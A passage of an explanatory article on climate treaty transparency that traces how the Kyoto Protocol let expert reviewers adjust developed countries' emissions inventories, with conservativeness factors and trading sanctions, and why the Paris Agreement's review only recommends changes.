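# Why the Paris Agreement dropped the Kyoto Protocol's power to correct national emissions inventories

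## Emissions inventories and the two groups of countries

A national greenhouse gas inventory is a country's yearly account of the gases that human activity on its territory adds to the atmosphere, and of the carbon dioxide that its forests and soils remove. Governments compile these accounts, source by source and gas by gas, under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Two later agreements under that treaty gave outside experts very different powers over the figures. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 allowed a review team to replace a faulty number in a developed country's inventory with its own estimate, which deliberately erred against the country and counted towards its emissions target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has reviewers examine the reports of both developed and developing countries, but they cannot change a number. They ask questions and recommend and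 encourage improvements.

### How a country arrives at its figure

No meter records the emissions of a whole country. Compilers calculate them, and most of the calculation is one multiplication, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, sets out in a primer on its inventory methods (IPCC (2008) is the source for the method described here):

emissions = activity data × emission factor

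Activity data measure how much of something people did in a year, such as the tonnes of coal they burned. The emission factor is the amount of gas that each unit gives off. In an invented example, power stations that burn 10 million tonnes of coal, at 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, emit 25 million tonnes. Compilers repeat this calculation for every category in four sectors (energy, industry, land use and farming, and waste) and add up the results. Some categories need more than multiplication. Rubbish in a landfill gives off methane for years, so compilers use a decay equation, and for forests they can compare the carbon in the standing wood at two dates.

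Some parts of an inventory are set by convention. National totals exclude emissions from fuel used in international shipping and aviation. Emissions from petrol count where the fuel was sold, so petrol bought in Luxembourg and burned in Germany counts towards Luxembourg's total. Carbon dioxide from burning wood is not counted as an energy emission in the national total, because the lost carbon should already appear under land use. Even careful compilers in two countries can therefore produce totals that cannot be compared if they follow different rules.

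Every input carries some error, so the total is an estimate. Frey, Penman and colleagues (2006), in the IPCC chapter *Uncertainties*, separate random error from bias. Random error is scatter around the true value. Compilers express it as a range that should contain the true value with 95 per cent probability, such as plus or minus 30 per cent for a poorly known source. Bias is consistent error in one direction. It arises when a compiler overlooks a process that emits gas, uses data that do not represent real conditions, or relies on a faulty instrument. Good practice is to remove bias before calculating the range, but Frey and colleagues concede that systematic errors are much harder to quantify. The range is therefore a poor guide to the mistakes a reviewer would most like to catch, such as a source the compiler left out, which the range does not cover.

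Such mistakes can be honest. A poor country may use a standard emission factor for its cattle because it has never had the money to measure its own herds. But a government may also keep an old factor because a better one would raise its reported emissions. A reviewer who sees only the number and the method cannot tell the two cases apart.

Which reporting errors help a country depends on how its target is set. In their 2005 decision on corrections, published by the UNFCCC, the Kyoto Parties (the states and the European bloc that had joined the treaty) listed the errors they wanted to prevent: emissions set too low, removals by forests and soils set too high, and base-year emissions set too high. Kyoto targets were percentages of base-year emissions, so overstating those emissions raised a country's limit. If a country emitted 100 units in its base year and promises a 5 per cent cut, its limit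 is 95. If it reports 110 for the base year instead, its limit becomes 104.5, and it can emit more than it used to while claiming a cut. An emission factor that is too low in both years helps the country much less than an error in only one of them, because it lowers the limit along with the reported total.

### Who writes the rules and who writes the figures

The IPCC develops the methods for national inventories, and the Parties' agreement to use them gives them legal force. In the Convention, governments promised to compile inventories using "comparable methodologies" that they would agree on together, and they chose the IPCC's. In 2002 they asked the panel to update its guidelines. More than 250 authors, nominated by governments and international organisations, wrote the new edition. It went through two rounds of review and drew over 6,000 comments before the panel accepted it in April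 2006.

The IPCC's acceptance of inventory guidelines does not bind countries. Diplomats have little control over the science of inventories, but the Parties decide separately which edition applies to whom and whether its use is required or only encouraged. According to the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, developed countries "shall use" the 2006 guidelines and "are encouraged" to use a 2013 supplement on wetlands. The panel adopted a further update in May 2019. A month later, van Asselt, Weikmans and Roberts (2019) pointed out in *Pocket Guide to Transparency under the UNFCCC*, a handbook for negotiators from developing countries, that the Parties still had to settle how to bring the update into their reporting rules.

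Governments produce the figures in their emissions inventories, and the Convention's secretariat compiles their reports and passes them on. Outside statistics are also less independent than they look. In the guidance for Kyoto reviewers, one mark of a suitable international source, such as the International Energy Agency, was that countries themselves had generated the data. Checking an inventory against such a source therefore often means comparing one set of government figures with another. This can reveal a mistake or a disagreement between ministries, but it is much less effective against a government that reports the same wrong number everywhere.

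### Two lists of countries

Governments adopted the Convention on 9 May 1992, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994. In Article 3, they undertook to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" (United Nations, 1992). This means that all countries share the problem, but those that did more to cause it and are better able to act should do more about it. The preamble justifies this on the grounds that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and that emissions per person in developing countries were still fairly low. It also reaffirms the sovereignty of states, a principle that opponents of outside checks could always appeal to.

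The UNFCCC divides its parties into two main groups, Annex I and non-Annex I. Its *Parties & Observers* describes Annex I as the industrialised countries that in 1992 belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, plus Russia and other countries then leaving central planning. All other parties are non-Annex I, and most of them are developing countries. A shorter list, Annex II, names the richer Annex I members, which must also help pay for developing countries' climate efforts.

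The lists have hardly changed. The United Nations (1992) annex, with its later amendments, has 43 entries, including the European Economic Community. A 1998 amendment added six of them, mostly because new states had formed, and Malta and Cyprus followed in 2010 and 2013. Governments had planned to review the lists by the end of 1998, but any change needed the approval of the country concerned, so a country could grow rich and stay outside Annex I for as long as it liked. Mexico and South Korea joined the OECD in the 1990s but remained non-Annex I Parties, in the same group as China, India and the poorest states of Africa.

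The treaty required inventories from all Parties from the start, but the deadlines and conditions differed. An Annex I Party had to send its first report within six months of the treaty's entry into force for that Party. A non-Annex I Party had three years, which could start when funding became available. The least developed countries could report when they chose. Under Article 4, how far developing countries carry out their commitments also depends on how far developed countries deliver money and technology.

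Later rules widened the gap. Annex I Parties had to submit a full inventory report every year, and since 2003, van Asselt and colleagues write, expert teams have reviewed each one. Non-Annex I Parties reported their inventory results in national communications, which were broader and less frequent, and which expert teams did not review. The Kyoto targets, and the reviewers' power to correct figures, applied only to developed countries.

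### Three degrees of outside review

If a government reports 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from its cement kilns, and a team of foreign experts concludes from the same production data that the figure is closer to 5 million, the team's mandate determines what it can do about the difference.

The mildest response is to comment. The experts ask how the government arrived at its number and suggest a better factor. The government doesn't have to answer, and the account still shows 4 million. International consultation and analysis, the review of developing countries' reports that governments agreed on at Cancún in 2010, works this way. Its terms require it to be non-confrontational and non-intrusive.

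A finding of inconsistency goes further, because the experts publish their conclusion that the number does not follow the agreed rules. The account still shows 4 million, but other governments, journalists and campaigners can cite an official document against it. Under Kyoto, a team could also raise a "question of implementation" and, if the country did not resolve it, refer the matter to the Protocol's Compliance Committee.

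Replacement is the strongest form of correction. The experts put their own number in place of the government's, so the account used to decide whether the country has met its target shows 5 million, or somewhat more for caution. Kyoto's rules called this an adjustment, and a country could contest it.

In practice, it is hard to separate a comment on an inventory from a finding of error, since suggesting the right emission factor implies that the present one is wrong. The work of Paris reviewers falls between the two. Under the UNFCCC rules that governments adopted at Katowice in 2018, they check whether a report is consistent with the requirements and publish "recommendations" on the mandatory ones. Replacing a country's figure is clearly different from finding an error in it, because only replacement changes the numbers.

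Countries that trade emission reductions under the Paris Agreement make "corresponding adjustments" so that they do not both claim the same reduction. If one country sells another a reduction of a million tonnes, the seller adds a million tonnes to its own balance and the buyer subtracts the same amount. The governments make these entries themselves, whether or not anyone doubts either inventory. The entries are unrelated to the Kyoto adjustment, in which reviewers overrode a figure they thought defective.

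### From 1992 to 2026

*Transparency negotiations*, the UNFCCC secretariat's short history of reporting and review, describes how separate rules for the two groups of countries became a common set over more than 30 years. The table adds the Kyoto steps.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Governments adopt the Convention; all Parties owe inventories, on different timetables |
| 1994 | The Convention enters into force |
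| 1997 | Governments adopt the Kyoto Protocol, with targets for developed countries and a power to correct their inventories |
| 2003 | Yearly expert review of each Annex I inventory begins |
| 2005 | The Kyoto Parties, meeting in Montreal, adopt the detailed rules for corrections |
| 2007 | In Bali, governments open talks that extend to checking developing countries' climate action |
| 2008 | Kyoto's first target period begins, to run until 2012 |
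| 2010 | At Cancún, developing countries accept two-yearly reports and a light review |
| 2013 | Kyoto's second target period begins |
| 2015 | Governments adopt the Paris Agreement, with one transparency framework for all Parties |
| 2018 | At Katowice, they adopt the detailed rules for Paris reporting and review |
| 2021 | At Glasgow, they agree the reporting tables and the training of reviewers |
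| 2024 | Reporting and review under the common Paris rules begin |
| 2026 | The Katowice rules approach their first official review, due by 2028 |

The last date comes from *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), a paper by C2ES, an American climate policy institute, on how governments should go about that review.

In 1992 a developing country could wait for funding before it reported at all. Since 2024 nearly every country has had to follow the same basic reporting requirements, with "flexibility" (lighter terms) for developing countries that declare they lack the capacity to meet them. Van Asselt and colleagues call the heavier reporting load on developing countries the major change under Paris. The UNFCCC's *Reference Manual for the Enhanced Transparency Framework under the Paris Agreement* (2022) likewise finds that the new demands are greatest for developing countries, since many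 of the requirements were already familiar to developed ones.

Reviewers' power over the figures weakened, but only for some countries. India and Brazil previously had no outside review, and experts now publish a report on their figures. For Germany and Japan, which had Kyoto targets, a review team that could once have replaced a number can now only recommend that the government change it. Governments could have kept the power to replace numbers for the countries already subject to it, or extended it to everyone along with the duty to report. They did neither, and it is far from clear that they deliberately rejected either option.

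## 1997–2005: the Kyoto Protocol lets reviewers replace a country's figure

At Kyoto in December 1997, developed countries accepted limits on their emissions from 2008 to 2012. Each country's limit for the five years together was its assigned amount, which it held as units that it could sell. Under the rules that governments adopted at Montreal in 2005, published in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006), one unit equals one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is a tonne of carbon dioxide or the amount of another gas that warms the climate as much.

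Once emission units had a price, an inventory error could earn a country money. A country that holds 100 million units and emits 100 million tonnes, but reports only 99 million, appears to have a million units to spare. If it sells them at €10 each (an invented price), it earns €10 million from the error, and the buyer can emit a million tonnes more than its own limit allows. Both countries would then appear to comply, but together they would exceed their limits by a million tonnes, whether or not the error was deliberate.

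Countries over their emissions limits also had a financial reason to under-report, because they had to buy units to cover the excess. If a country failed to do so, the Protocol's Compliance Committee would deduct 1.3 tonnes from its next assigned amount for every excess tonne and suspend its right to sell units. Given these incentives, advice alone was a weak remedy for under-reporting.

### What the treaty left open

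Article 5.2 of the Protocol requires developed countries to estimate their emissions with methods that the IPCC has accepted and that governments agreed on at Kyoto. If a country does not use these methods, "appropriate adjustments shall be applied". The Parties were to agree at their first meeting on how to calculate the adjustments, but the article does not say who should make them. Article 8 provides for teams of experts to examine each developed country's reports and identify problems, but it does not mention adjustments.

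In 1997, governments agreed that faulty figures would be corrected, but did not decide who would correct them or whether the country concerned could object. The UNFCCC secretariat's note *Elements of Articles 7 and 8 and methodologies for adjustments* (2000) records their progress by spring 2000. It draws on governments' written submissions and a workshop held in Bonn from 14 to 16 March, but seldom identifies which government held a particular view.

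The principle was no longer in much dispute. In late 1999, in the Convention's standing body for scientific advice, governments had concluded that a country's figure should be adjusted only if the data were incomplete or the country had departed from IPCC guidance. The adjusted figure would replace the country's own when its emissions were compared with its assigned amount. Governments also thought that adjustments could be part of the expert reviews, but they put off deciding who should apply them.

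Participants in Bonn wanted countries to have the chance to fix their own mistakes first, and the secretariat suggested treating adjustment as a last resort. If a country corrected its figure during the review, the change would not count as an adjustment. But participants also wanted any replacement figure to err to the country's disadvantage, so that governments would still have a reason to follow the IPCC's methods. If reviewers simply supplied their best estimate, a government could skip compiling a proper inventory and leave the work to the reviewers.

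In the reviews then under way, governments often took three to six months to answer questions or comment on a draft. Participants proposed fixed deadlines because a trading system could not work if its figures took years to settle. The secretariat sketched a timetable, which it called speculative. The process would end eight months after a country submitted its inventory if no adjustment was necessary, and 22 months after if one was. The secretariat also warned that yearly reviews would very probably need more money and staff, and it could not yet tell whether experts working without pay from the secretariat would be enough.

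Participants also wanted different teams to treat the same fault in the same way. The workshop recommended a ranked list of methods, and the United States had already submitted one for fuel combustion. If a country's emission factor was wrong, for example, reviewers should use the IPCC's default. The UNFCCC's technical paper *Preliminary options for methodologies to apply adjustments under article 5.2* (2000) summarised seven consultants' reports on how to fill gaps in each sector. The secretariat doubted that very detailed methods would be worth the effort if few inventories needed correcting.

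The secretariat's Bonn draft sorted errors by severity and listed "suspected fraud" among the possible mistakes. Under the rules that governments eventually adopted, a problem is instead a failure to follow the agreed guidelines, and review teams must refrain from political judgement. Reviewers therefore did not have to decide whether an error was deliberate. They could correct the figure without accusing anyone, which made the power easier to accept and to use.

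Trading remained contentious. One proposal required a country to show that it met its reporting duties before it could trade, while another let it trade unless it was found not to meet them. The final rules combined the two by setting out requirements but treating a country as meeting them 16 months after it submitted its opening report, unless the Compliance Committee ruled otherwise.

Governments had hoped to finish the rules by the end of 2000. They agreed on the main text at Marrakesh in 2001 and the technical methods in 2003. The Protocol's Parties adopted the package at Montreal in late 2005, months after the treaty entered into force. The central text is decision 20/CMP.1, in another volume of the same *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006).

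### From a suspected error to a new figure

A review team could adjust a figure only if the data were incomplete or the country had prepared them in a way that was inconsistent with IPCC guidance. A surprisingly low number was not enough. If a country had entered emissions in the wrong category but its total was right, the team would recommend moving them and leave the total alone.

If a country did not explain its figures well enough for the review team to judge them, the team was to start the adjustment procedure. If the country failed to hand over the necessary data, the team had to assume that the estimate broke the guidelines. This presumption made up for the reviewers' lack of power to force a country to cooperate. Each country was due at least one visit during the target period, but it could refuse the visit or keep its spreadsheets to itself, and the team would then assume that the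 figure was wrong. Commercial secrecy was a weak reason to withhold data, because a country could supply confidential data to experts who had to keep it secret even after their service ended.

Governments and, where appropriate, international organisations nominated experts, and the secretariat chose each team from a list of these nominees. The experts served in a personal capacity, and none could be a national of the country under review. Each team had two leaders, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Experts from India or Brazil could therefore help correct Germany's inventory.

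The weeks below are counted from the inventory's due date and assume that each side used all its time.

| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 | The team completes a first check for missing or badly formatted data |
| 25 | The team sends the country a list of problems and marks those that would need an adjustment |
| 31 | The country has answered and, if the team asked for them, may have sent revised estimates |
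| 39 | The team has written a draft report, with any adjusted figures |
| 43 | The country has commented and accepted or rejected each adjustment |
| 47 | The team has finished its report |

A country whose national language was not an official UN language could have up to four more weeks to comment, which brought the total to 51 weeks, within the one-year limit for the review.

The country's best chance to avoid an adjustment came in the six weeks after it received the list. The review team had to explain why it thought an adjustment was necessary and advise the country on how to correct the problem. If the country then supplied an estimate that the team accepted, the team made no adjustment and the country avoided the penalty margin. A government that knew its own cattle or gas pipelines well could usually expect to do better with its own revised figure than with the reviewers' figure.

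### How the reviewers calculated it

Reviewers were supposed to replace as little of a country's estimate as possible. If only the emission factor was wrong, they kept the country's activity data and changed the factor. They were supposed to prefer national data that the country had already provided, unless those data had caused the problem, and otherwise turn to recognised international sources. The guidance told them to avoid lengthy searches and not to generate new national data, and eight weeks was too short for a proper study of a country's farms.

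They chose from five basic methods, in order of priority:

1. **Default calculation.** The team multiplies activity data by the IPCC's standard emission factor. The IPCC calls this simplest level of method "tier 1".
2. **Extrapolation.** If the country has sound estimates for most other years, the team extends the trend to the faulty one.
3. **Extrapolation with a driver.** The team extends the trend with the help of a related quantity, such as population, national income or the number of oil wells drilled.
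4. **Correlation within the inventory.** The team estimates one gas or source from another. It can calculate methane from burning fuel, for example, if it knows the carbon dioxide from the same fuel.
5. **Averages from similar countries.** The team works out a rate, such as emissions per person, for a group of comparable countries and applies it to the country under review.

The order was flexible. If a country had a consistent series of estimates with no more than two years missing, simple extrapolation was the most suitable method. For the fifth method, reviewers could use data only from developed countries whose own figures had passed review without an adjustment for the same source. In exceptional cases, a team could use a method that was not on the list, but it had to justify its choice in the report. If the same problem returned in a later year, the team was to use the same method where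 possible, for consistency.

### The margin against the country

The first calculation gave an estimate. The team then multiplied it by a conservativeness factor:

M × CF = adjusted estimate

M is the replaced component, such as an emission factor, or the whole estimate if more than one component was faulty. CF is the conservativeness factor, which gave a larger margin the more uncertain the quantity was. Most of the uncertainty ranges came from the IPCC's guidance, and experts used their judgement for the rest.

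| Uncertainty of the quantity | Band assigned | Factor for emissions in a target-period year | Factor for base-year emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | 20% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 40% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 75% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 150% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The factors raised target-period emissions and lowered base-year emissions, because errors in the opposite direction would have helped the country. For removals by forests and soils, they lowered the target-period figure and raised the base-year one. The carbon content of fuel in power stations is well known, so its factor was only 1.02. Nitrous oxide from the same power stations is very hard to estimate, so its factor was 1.37.

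Behind these numbers lies a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve that suits quantities that cannot fall below zero. The factor for a target-period year is the 75th percentile of the uncertainty range, and the factor for the base year is the 25th. The decision contains no formula. The following one is a reconstruction with no official standing, but it reproduces all ten numbers in the table:

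- target-period factor = (1 + u)^0.344
- base-year factor = 1 ÷ (1 + u)^0.344

Here u is the assigned band as a fraction, so 40 per cent is 0.4. The formula assumes that the distribution has a median of 1 and that 1 + u is the top of its 95 per cent range. On a logarithmic scale, the top of that range lies 1.96 standard deviations above the median and the 75th percentile lies 0.674 above it. The 75th percentile is therefore 1 + u raised to the power of 0.674/1.96, or 0.344. For the 40 per cent band, 1.4 to the power of 0.344 is 1.12.

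The 75th percentile is a moderate choice, because if the uncertainty range is right, there is still about a one-in-four chance that true emissions are higher than the adjusted figure. A government that privately knew its emissions were very high could gain by accepting the adjustment and saying nothing more. Reviewers could use another approach if they judged the result too lenient, but they had to recognise the problem first.

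An example with invented data shows what an adjustment could cost. A country has 2 million cattle and reports that each one belches 40 kg of methane a year, or 80,000 tonnes (80 kt) in all, but it cannot document the source of the 40 kg figure. The review team accepts the number of cattle but replaces the emission factor with a default of 50 kg, which gives 100 kt. Methane from cattle's digestion falls in the 40 per cent band, so the team multiplies by 1.12 and arrives at 112 kt, which is 32 kt more than the country reported. At the warming value of 21 then in use, the increase equals 672 kt of carbon dioxide, or 672,000 units. The default emission factor accounts for 420,000 of these and the margin for the other 252,000. At an invented price of €10 per unit, the government loses €6.7 million for that year.

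Adjustments could only work against a country. In a target-period year, reviewers could not adjust a country's emissions below the figure it had reported. Suppose the same government had used an undocumented factor of 60 kg and reported 120 kt. The reviewers' calculation would still give 112 kt, so the 120 kt would stand even though the method broke the guidelines. In the base year, reviewers could not adjust a country's emissions upward.

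This one-sidedness could make a country's emissions appear to rise when it had simply made the same mistake throughout. If it had used 40 kg a head in both the base year and 2008, with the same number of cattle, its true emissions from cattle would not have changed. The team would raise the 2008 figure to 112 kt. For the base year, the calculation would give 50 × 0.89, or 44.5 kg a head, which is more than the country had reported, so the 80 kt would stay. The adjusted figures would then show cattle emissions growing by 40 per cent. The country could avoid this by correcting both years itself before reviewers fixed its base year, which gave governments a strong reason to recheck old figures early.

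Errors in the base year also had a larger effect. Suppose the country had claimed 70 kg a head for its 2 million cattle in the base year, and so reported 140 kt. The adjusted figure of 89 kt would be lower by 51 kt, or 1,071 kt of carbon dioxide equivalent. If the country's limit were 95 per cent of base-year emissions over five years, its assigned amount would shrink by about 5.1 million tonnes. The cattle adjustment for 2008 amounted to 0.67 million tonnes.

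### Recommendation, objection and ruling

Under the UNFCCC guidance, reviewers calculated, documented and recommended an adjustment rather than replacing the country's figure themselves. The country then had to accept or reject the adjustment, with reasons. If it accepted, the new figure went into the accounts. Missing the deadline counted as acceptance. If it objected, the review team sent the objection and the team's recommendation to the Compliance Committee.

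Disputes went to the committee's enforcement branch, ten people with legal experience whom the Parties elected to serve as individuals. The branch had 12 weeks to decide whether to apply the adjustment and could ask outside experts for advice. If its members could not agree, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes, including majorities of both the developed-country and developing-country members. A country could appeal to the full meeting of the Parties only against a ruling on the emissions target itself, and only if it believed it had been denied due process, so the branch's decision on a disputed adjustment was final.

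Even after an adjustment for a target-period year was accepted, the country could submit a better estimate for that year, as long as it did so no later than with its inventory for 2012. If the review team accepted the new estimate, it replaced the adjustment. The enforcement branch also settled any disagreement about this. But a revised estimate could not replace an adjustment to the base year once the country's assigned amount was fixed, because changing the base-year figure would have changed the number of units in circulation after trading had started.

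An adjustment changed the figure in the accounts that compared a country's emissions with its Kyoto units, but it left the national inventory unchanged. The country still had to produce a proper estimate of its own. The Parties described adjustments as an incentive to report well, and a country that had accepted one had to describe in its next inventory what it had done to improve the estimate.

There was some legal doubt about the Compliance Committee. Article 18 of the Protocol requires an amendment for compliance procedures with binding consequences, but at Montreal the Parties adopted the procedures by an ordinary decision. They also noted a proposal from Saudi Arabia for an amendment and opened talks on one, aiming for a decision in 2007. The doubt applied more to the committee's penalties than to the adjustments, which had their own basis in Article 5.2.

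### Losing the right to trade

An adjustment cost a country units. A large enough adjustment, or a repeated one, could also shut it out of the market. Decision 15/CMP.1, in the UNFCCC report, lists five ways in which a developed country could fail the reporting requirements for trading:

- it submitted its inventory more than six weeks late;
- it left out a source that had made up 7 per cent or more of its emissions in its most recent reviewed inventory to include that source;
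- in any single year, its adjusted emissions exceeded its reported emissions by more than 7 per cent;
- the yearly percentages by which adjustments raised its emissions added up to more than 20 over the target period;
- reviewers adjusted the same key source (one that weighs heavily in the national total or its trend) in three years, and that source made up at least 2 per cent of emissions.

The last rule exempted countries that had admitted a weakness before the target period began by asking the Compliance Committee's advisory branch for help, and that were receiving that help.

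The limits could be breached by a single large fault or by a smaller one that a government repeatedly failed to fix. Suppose the country in the example reports total emissions of 60 million tonnes a year. The cattle adjustment of 672,000 tonnes raises that by 1.1 per cent, far below the 7 per cent limit, and five such years would add up to only 5.6 per cent. But the 80 kt of methane it reports from cattle equals 1.68 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 2.8 per cent of its emissions. If the cattle are a key source, a third adjustment would breach the rule on repeated faults. In a country that reported only 9 million tonnes in total, the same adjustment would come to 7.5 per cent, so the first one would breach the 7 per cent limit.

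These sanctions did not apply to faults in forest accounts in the first target period. The quality test for trading covered only emissions from energy, industry, farming and waste, although a country still had to submit its yearly account of removals. If a country estimated its forest figures badly, reviewers could adjust them and reduce its credit, but the country would keep its right to trade. Forest figures were among the most uncertain in any inventory, so a strict test of them might have excluded many countries from trading.

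A country that crossed a limit remained eligible until the enforcement branch found that it had failed a requirement and suspended it. The branch followed a faster procedure for these cases, with two weeks for a preliminary check, six to reach a provisional finding, four for the country's reply and two for the final decision, or 14 weeks in total if the country did not ask for a hearing. A suspended country could apply for reinstatement, and the branch had to restore its eligibility if a review team reported that the problem was solved, unless the branch itself still saw a problem.

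Suspension threatened buyers as well as sellers. After the last review of the target period, countries had 100 days to acquire the units they still lacked, but a suspended country could not use them. If it was over its limit, it would miss its target even if it could afford enough units, and it would face a deduction of 1.3 tonnes for every excess tonne.

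## 2006–2023: how the power to correct was used, and where it survived

Review teams could first adjust a country's figures in 2007, when they began to examine the reports that fixed each country's assigned amount. They kept the power through two target periods, and governments settled the accounts of the second only in 2023. It is hard to establish how often the teams used it, because the yearly accounting reports that the UNFCCC secretariat published from 2008 onwards for countries with Kyoto targets do not include a total for adjustments.

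### What the accounts leave out

Belgium, for example, had to report its 2008 emissions by April 2010. A review team examined the inventory and wrote a report, the secretariat forwarded it to the Compliance Committee, and a figure of 133,253,794 tonnes went into the accounts. The UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2011) gives that figure as a single total for all Belgian sources outside forestry. If the reviewers had adjusted a Belgian estimate, the total would include the extra tonnes. The table has no line for adjustments and does not give the total that Belgium first submitted, so a reader cannot use it to work out whether the reviewers added anything.

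The accounts alone don't show how many adjustments the review teams made, in which countries and source categories, or how many tonnes the adjustments added. Finding them means reading the reviews one at a time. The index in the UNFCCC's *Other reports submitted prior to 2017 and forwarded to the Compliance Committee* lists 38 reviews of initial reports, in which teams could adjust base-year figures, and 188 reviews of the 2010 to 2014 submissions, which covered emissions from 2008 to 2012. An adjustment that counted towards a first-period target could be in any of these 226 documents. A UNFCCC draft decision asked the secretariat to archive adjustments, but for the use of later review teams.

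### Did countries revise their figures to avoid an adjustment?

The power to adjust inventories may have worked mainly as a threat, so a low number of adjustments would not show that it had no effect. Under a UNFCCC draft, a review team could start calculating an adjustment only after the country had had opportunities to correct the problem. A country that supplied an acceptable estimate of its own also avoided the margin that reviewers applied against it. These rules gave a government that expected to lose the argument good reason to revise its inventory first.

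But teams would also have made few adjustments if most inventories were sound, if the experts disliked confronting governments, or if they ran out of time to find the faults. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how many problems the teams listed as candidates for adjustment and how many of those the countries then fixed. The accounts give neither number, because they record revised estimates in the same way as original ones.

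Countries often revised their own figures. In 2013, the countries with Kyoto targets reported emissions of 9,339.1 million tonnes for 2011, and expert teams reviewed that total. A year later, the same countries put their 2011 emissions at 9,313.8 million tonnes, 0.3 per cent less. The UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2014) attributes the change mainly to the countries' own recalculations.

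Reviewers could only raise a target-period figure, so fear of an adjustment would explain an upward revision but not a downward one. The comparison also begins after the 2013 reviews, so it misses any change a country made under pressure while reviewers were still examining its inventory.

The first three countries in the secretariat's alphabetical list each raised their 2008 figure a year after the review that had settled on a lower one.

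| Country | 2008 emissions after review of the 2010 submission (million tonnes) | 2008 emissions as resubmitted in 2011 (million tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 549.5 | 550.9 | +0.3% |
| Austria | 86.6 | 87.0 | +0.4% |
| Belgium | 133.3 | 135.2 | +1.4% |

Belgium added 1.9 million tonnes to its emissions estimate for a year that reviewers had already finished checking. It may have been following their recommendations, or its statisticians may have obtained better data. Three countries are too few to show a pattern.

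The threat of correction cannot have mattered equally to all Parties. The UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2015) shows that 12 of the 37 Parties emitted more than their assigned amounts between 2008 and 2012, by between 2.6 per cent (Italy) and 26.8 per cent (Luxembourg). They had to cover the gap with forest credits or units from elsewhere, so they needed another unit for every tonne that reviewers added.

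Russia, by contrast, had emitted 33 per cent less than its assigned amount and Ukraine 57 per cent less. Reviewers would have had to raise the estimate of Russia's emissions by almost half to use up its spare units. The Parties together had been allowed to emit 10.9 billion tonnes more than they did, and Russia and Ukraine accounted for about three-quarters of that surplus.

The surplus also reduced the value of each unit, and therefore the financial penalty from an adjustment. By December 2015, governments were noting in a UNFCCC decision that low prices for credits from projects in developing countries, one kind of Kyoto unit, had left a fund for climate adaptation short of money. For a country with units to spare, losing the right to sell them was the greater danger, but that danger also shrank as prices fell. The claim that countries revised their figures out of fear is therefore most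 plausible for the 12 that were over their limits, and for sellers while units still fetched a good price. The claim is inferred from the incentives the rules created, since no published count of revised estimates supports it.

### Whether review improved the inventories

In *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, Tinus Pulles (2016) compared the cost of the reviews with the changes in the reported figures. He was a lead reviewer and wrote the paper as the first target period was closing.

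To estimate how much work the reviews took, Pulles sent a short questionnaire to about 200 reviewers and secretariat staff, asking how many days they spent on each task, and 46 answered. The two main forms of review were in-country reviews, in which six experts spent a week with one government's inventory staff, and centralised reviews, in which about a dozen experts met in Bonn and covered three to five countries in a week. Including preparation and report writing, an in-country review took roughly 150 working days and a centralised one 83 days per country. About a fifth of the 40 to 44 reviews each year were in-country, so 40 reviews took 8 × 150 + 32 × 83 = 3,856 days, which Pulles rounds to about 4,000. That is about 18 people working full time at 220 days a year. Secretariat staff did about a quarter of the work.

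To measure the effect, Pulles looked at how much countries' estimates of their 2008 emissions changed between submissions. Countries first reported these emissions in 2010 and reported them again in each of the next four years, which gave him five estimates. He assumed that most of the recalculations were improvements prompted by review, either by the country's own checkers or by the UN teams.

Countries' emissions estimates changed very little from one submission to the next. In the main sectors other than forestry, most changes were between 0.03 and 3 per cent, with about as many decreases as increases. The changes stayed within the uncertainty of the national totals, which countries generally put at 3 to 8 per cent. Pulles, who compared the review process to "using a sledgehammer to crack a nut", concluded that nobody could show the later estimates to be closer to the truth than the earlier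 ones. Even if reviewers had caused every change, adjustments included, the effect on the totals would have been insignificant.

The even split between increases and decreases counts against one version of the threat argument. If countries had routinely understated their emissions and reviewers had routinely made them raise their estimates, increases should outnumber decreases. But revisions that countries made under pressure would be hard to spot among the many they made for other reasons.

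The study also started late, covering five submissions from 2010 to 2014. By 2010 the teams had examined every country's initial report, and yearly reviews had been running since the early 2000s. If those reviews had removed the worst faults, the later submissions would look stable because the reviews had worked. Pulles had no unreviewed inventories to compare with. His data did include the United States, which had no Kyoto target and so faced review without adjustments, but he does not say whether its figures followed a different pattern. And if a country left the same source out of all five submissions, the omission would look like stability in his data.

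He thought the reviews were worthwhile because they made inventories more transparent, complete and comparable, gave governments confidence in one another's data and deterred cheating. His evidence that quality improved is that the written reports accompanying the inventories grew longer, which is a weak measure. His statistics include no country that was left free to cheat, so they cannot show whether the reviews deterred cheating.

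Forestry estimates were less consistent. Five countries, including Germany and Australia, reported their land sector for the same year as a source of emissions in some submissions and as a net remover in others. The accounts for 2008 contain similar jumps. Between its 2010 and 2011 submissions, Australia raised its estimate of net emissions from planting and clearing forests by 3.0 million tonnes, more than twice the change in its estimate of all other emissions. Belgium's forest figure changed from a small source to a small sink. Pulles thought the IPCC's guidance was probably at fault. If the cause was real scientific uncertainty, he added, it would be wise to leave the sector out of the reports.

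The weakness of Pulles's argument is that the Kyoto accounts treated each reviewed total as exact. A change of 1 per cent may be scientifically meaningless, but for Germany it came to 9.4 million tonnes a year, and Germany needed a unit to cover each tonne. Pulles accepted that uncertainty had direct financial consequences and that science could not solve the problem.

He was less worried that the uncertainty could decide whether a country had met its target, because he thought this had not happened in the first period. The final accounts make that less clear. Dutch emissions were 0.4 per cent below the country's assigned amount, Irish emissions were 1.8 per cent below and Italian emissions were 2.6 per cent above. All three gaps are smaller than 3 per cent, the bottom of his uncertainty range. An upward correction averaging less than half a per cent of annual emissions would have put the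 Netherlands over its assigned amount.

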